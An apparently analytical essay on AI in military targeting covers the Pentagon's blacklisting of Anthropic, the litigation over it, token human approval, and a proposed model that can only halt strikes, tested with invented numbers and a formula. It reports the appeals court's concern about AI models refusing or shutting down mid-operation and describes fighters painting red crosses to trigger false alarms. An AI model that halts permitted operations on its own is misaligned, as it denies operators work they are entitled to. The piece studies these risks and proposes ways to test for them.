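On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

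On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority found it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses, and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

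Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (petition summarised in Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but the court had not decided by 20 November.

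A developer's one good claim to draw such a line is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei made this argument in an email to Michael in January. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits existed only on paper. The company can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon can also switch vendors, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others who had never raised its concerns.

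### When approval is only a formality

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely. An officer who glances at each nomination and clicks "approve" is still in the loop, so the definition sets no minimum for the time or information the officer gets.

*Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 legal analysis, therefore calls such red lines a "remarkably low bar". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, wrote it with Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht. They think the focus on weapons without any human involvement distracts from the decision-support systems that the same companies are helping to build. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that pace, one person could approve the whole list in about five working weeks.

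Villar goes further, arguing that human approval gives these systems an illusion of legitimacy. She says an officer who receives a finished target doesn't know enough about its surroundings to make sense of the data, so the approval can't be a real legal assessment. Her claim that AI does not infer contextual information is outdated, because VLMs do, although nobody knows how reliably. But her main objection is to what the officer receives, and a better model doesn't resolve it. A more convincing nomination might even make the officer less likely to ask for the evidence behind it.

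Human approval can still be useful when the reviewer has the evidence and the time to question it. The military lawyer who questioned the Uruzgan strike had the video in front of him and time to ask for missing facts, while an officer with only a list and 20 seconds has neither.

### A model that can only stop a strike

People could find and propose every target, while a model could hold up a strike but never suggest one. Arkin's ethical governor was meant to restrain a robot in a similar way, but here the software would restrain people. This fits the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, since the model only has to find a reason for doubt. It also avoids some of the moral objections that apply even to an accurate model, because no machine decides that anyone should die.

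In an example with invented numbers, officers propose 1,000 strikes, of which 900 are lawful and 100 would hit civilians by mistake. Staff check the proposals and catch half of the mistakes, so 50 remain. For simplicity, assume they never reject a lawful strike. A model then examines the remaining 950 proposals and flags 80% of the mistaken strikes and, wrongly, 10% of the lawful ones.

The model raises 130 alarms, 40 correct and 90 false. If every alarm stops a strike, mistaken strikes fall from 50 to 10. The model missed those ten, and they would have happened without it.

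More than two thirds of this model's alarms are false, which would be poor performance for a system that nominates targets. But a false alarm here lets a lawful target survive for a while, whereas a false nomination can kill a civilian. Because of this difference in harm, a model could be useful for halting strikes long before anyone should let it propose them.

The 90 false alarms can still do harm by delaying strikes. If the target is a fixed building, as at Minab, a day's delay usually loses little. But a truck carrying rockets may be gone in ten minutes, and its rockets may then kill soldiers or other civilians. Soldiers under fire may not be able to wait at all, and a ship that holds its fire against an incoming missile may sink. Halts make most sense for planned strikes and for targets a drone can keep watching. In other cases, the appeals court's worry about models shutting down mid-operation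 is reasonable.

An officer would also need the power to lift a halt, or the software would be making the final decision. This officer should be someone other than the person who proposed the strike, and should record their name and their reason for lifting the halt so that investigators would know whom to ask if the strike killed civilians.

### Fake ambulances and ignored alarms

Fighters who learn that a model stops strikes on ambulances will paint red crosses on their trucks. Suppose they paint 200 of the 900 lawful targets and the model flags all 200. False alarms rise from 90 to 270, and only 13% of alarms are now correct. The paint protects the fighters, and officers who see so many false alarms learn to disbelieve the alarm even when the ambulance is real.

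Halt-only use does prevent a more dangerous kind of deception from starting a strike. A sign may still make a model mistake a civilian car for its target, as happened in the experiment with the police car, but the model can't propose a strike.

Even without deception, officers may stop paying attention to an alarm that is wrong more than two thirds of the time. The share of false alarms rises as staff get better at catching mistakes themselves. If they caught 90 of the 100 mistakes, the model would raise eight correct alarms and 90 false ones.

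The number of alarms may be manageable. Shoker and Dorsey put the Iran campaign at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At the example's alarm rate, that would mean about 47 alarms a day. If each took half an hour to resolve, three officers on eight-hour shifts could handle them. A day with 1,000 strikes would need about nine officers. Commanders in a hurry may still override the alarms, as they reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before Minab.

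The most serious objection is that people will treat the absence of an alarm as clearance. The model has no authority to approve anything, but staff who have seen it catch many mistakes may check less carefully. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven in this way before the Minab strike.

The number of mistaken strikes depends on all of these things together:

mistaken strikes = M × (1 − c) × (1 − s × h)

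M is the number of mistaken proposals, c is the share that staff catch, s is the share of the rest that the model flags, and h is the share of those correct alarms that officers heed. The formula assumes that the model would also flag a share s of the mistakes that staff would have caught.

| Situation | c | s | h | Mistaken strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 50% | none | none | 50 |
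| Staff check and officers heed every correct alarm | 50% | 80% | 100% | 10 |
| Officers override half of the correct alarms | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Staff stop checking | 0% | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| Staff stop checking and officers override half | 0% | 80% | 50% | 60 |
| Staff stop checking and the model does badly in a new place | 0% | 30% | 100% | 70 |

A model that can only stop strikes can still cause more of them to hit civilians. This happens when staff become careless and also ignore the model's alarms, or when they come to depend on a model that misses most mistakes. If staff were only careless, or only ignored alarms, civilians would still be safer than without the model.

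Armed forces could make staff record their own reasons for a strike before showing them whether the model raised an alarm, and keep any reassuring green tick off the screen. They could also slip known mistakes into the queue to measure how many of them staff still catch. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### What testing would have to show

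Moral weight is how far a person can justifiably base a decision to use lethal force on a model's output. How much weight an output deserves depends on the evidence behind it and on how it may be used.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that current tests measure the wrong thing. AI companies mostly test models alone, in static conditions, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover the law of armed conflict. But a targeting decision also depends on the model's data and screens, the people using it, their chain of command and the pace of the work. A model that does well on a benchmark may do badly when officers have to get through thousands of its outputs quickly. In the table above, for example, four rows use the same model, but the number of mistaken strikes ranges from 10 to 60.

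The most important test is therefore a trial of the whole team. Trained crews, some with the model and some without, would work through realistic scenarios at wartime speed. The testers would know who in each scenario is a civilian, and would count mistaken strikes, lawful strikes that crews wrongly stopped, and total strikes, since a faster team may also attack more often. They should also run the trial at a slower pace to find out how much of any harm haste causes.

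Such a trial need not be very large if the model greatly reduces mistakes. If crews without the model made a mistaken strike in 5% of decisions and crews with it in 1%, about 280 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 decisions in each group. Decisions by the same crew tend to resemble one another, so a real trial would need more decisions than these estimates.

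The crews without the model provide the human standard, which should be high, because almost any software would look good compared with rushed analysts who have no lawyer. Speed is also no substitute for accuracy. The Pentagon says tools from its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. But, as Shoker and Dorsey point out, nobody has independently verified the claim, and it doesn't show that the information was right. The centre's staff shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

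If a team fails, testers need to know why. Giving the model accurate written reports, as in the experiment with tanks, would show whether it misread the pictures or reasoned badly from them. Testers need a similar test for the officers, because an officer who never noticed an alarm needs a different remedy from one who noticed and overrode it.

Test results also go out of date. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that Directive 3000.09 calls for review after updates but doesn't define the "substantial" update that should trigger it. The boundary is clearer with Claude, because a deployed model never changes and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud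 providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and compare its answers with those of people. The order describes tests of a model's responses to prompts, which would not reveal whether staff have stopped checking the model's answers. A new data source, a reworded prompt, a redesigned screen or a new region could change how a team performs without any change to the model, so these should trigger retesting too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, even if its training data covered both.

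They also propose a way to decide which systems need this scrutiny. Regulators would look at how a system behaves rather than ask whether it is "autonomous". A system would qualify if it can't function without machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets and that contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force. It would qualify whether or not a person oversees it. Their examples include Project Maven, so the definition covers decision-support systems that the UN draft and the ICRC's treaty proposal leave out.

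This definition is an improvement, but calling Maven a kind of lethal autonomous weapon will probably restart the argument the definition was meant to end. The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that nominates targets from one that can only halt strikes, since both advise on lethal force. Under the proposal, a standing international forum would agree on standards, and each government would test its own systems. Membership would be voluntary, which would make the forum easier to start but unable to stop a government from deploying an untested system.

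The law already requires something similar for weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises people counts as any of these. It is hard to see a good reason to exempt a model that nominates targets, because a systematic error in its list can do as much harm as one in a missile's guidance.

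Shoker and Dorsey also want to shift the burden of proof, so that states must show before deployment that a system can operate within the law, rather than the public having to show afterwards that it caused harm. One objection is that delay can also kill people, if crews would have made fewer mistakes with the model. This objection has some merit for models that halt strikes. An armed force could reasonably start using one on planned strikes after a fairly small trial, provided it kept measuring how many mistakes staff caught without the model's help. If the model worked, the law might come to require it, since Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology which makes further precautions feasible can raise the standard an attacker must meet. A model that nominates targets should have to pass a much harder test, in which officers working at wartime speed reliably reject its bad nominations.
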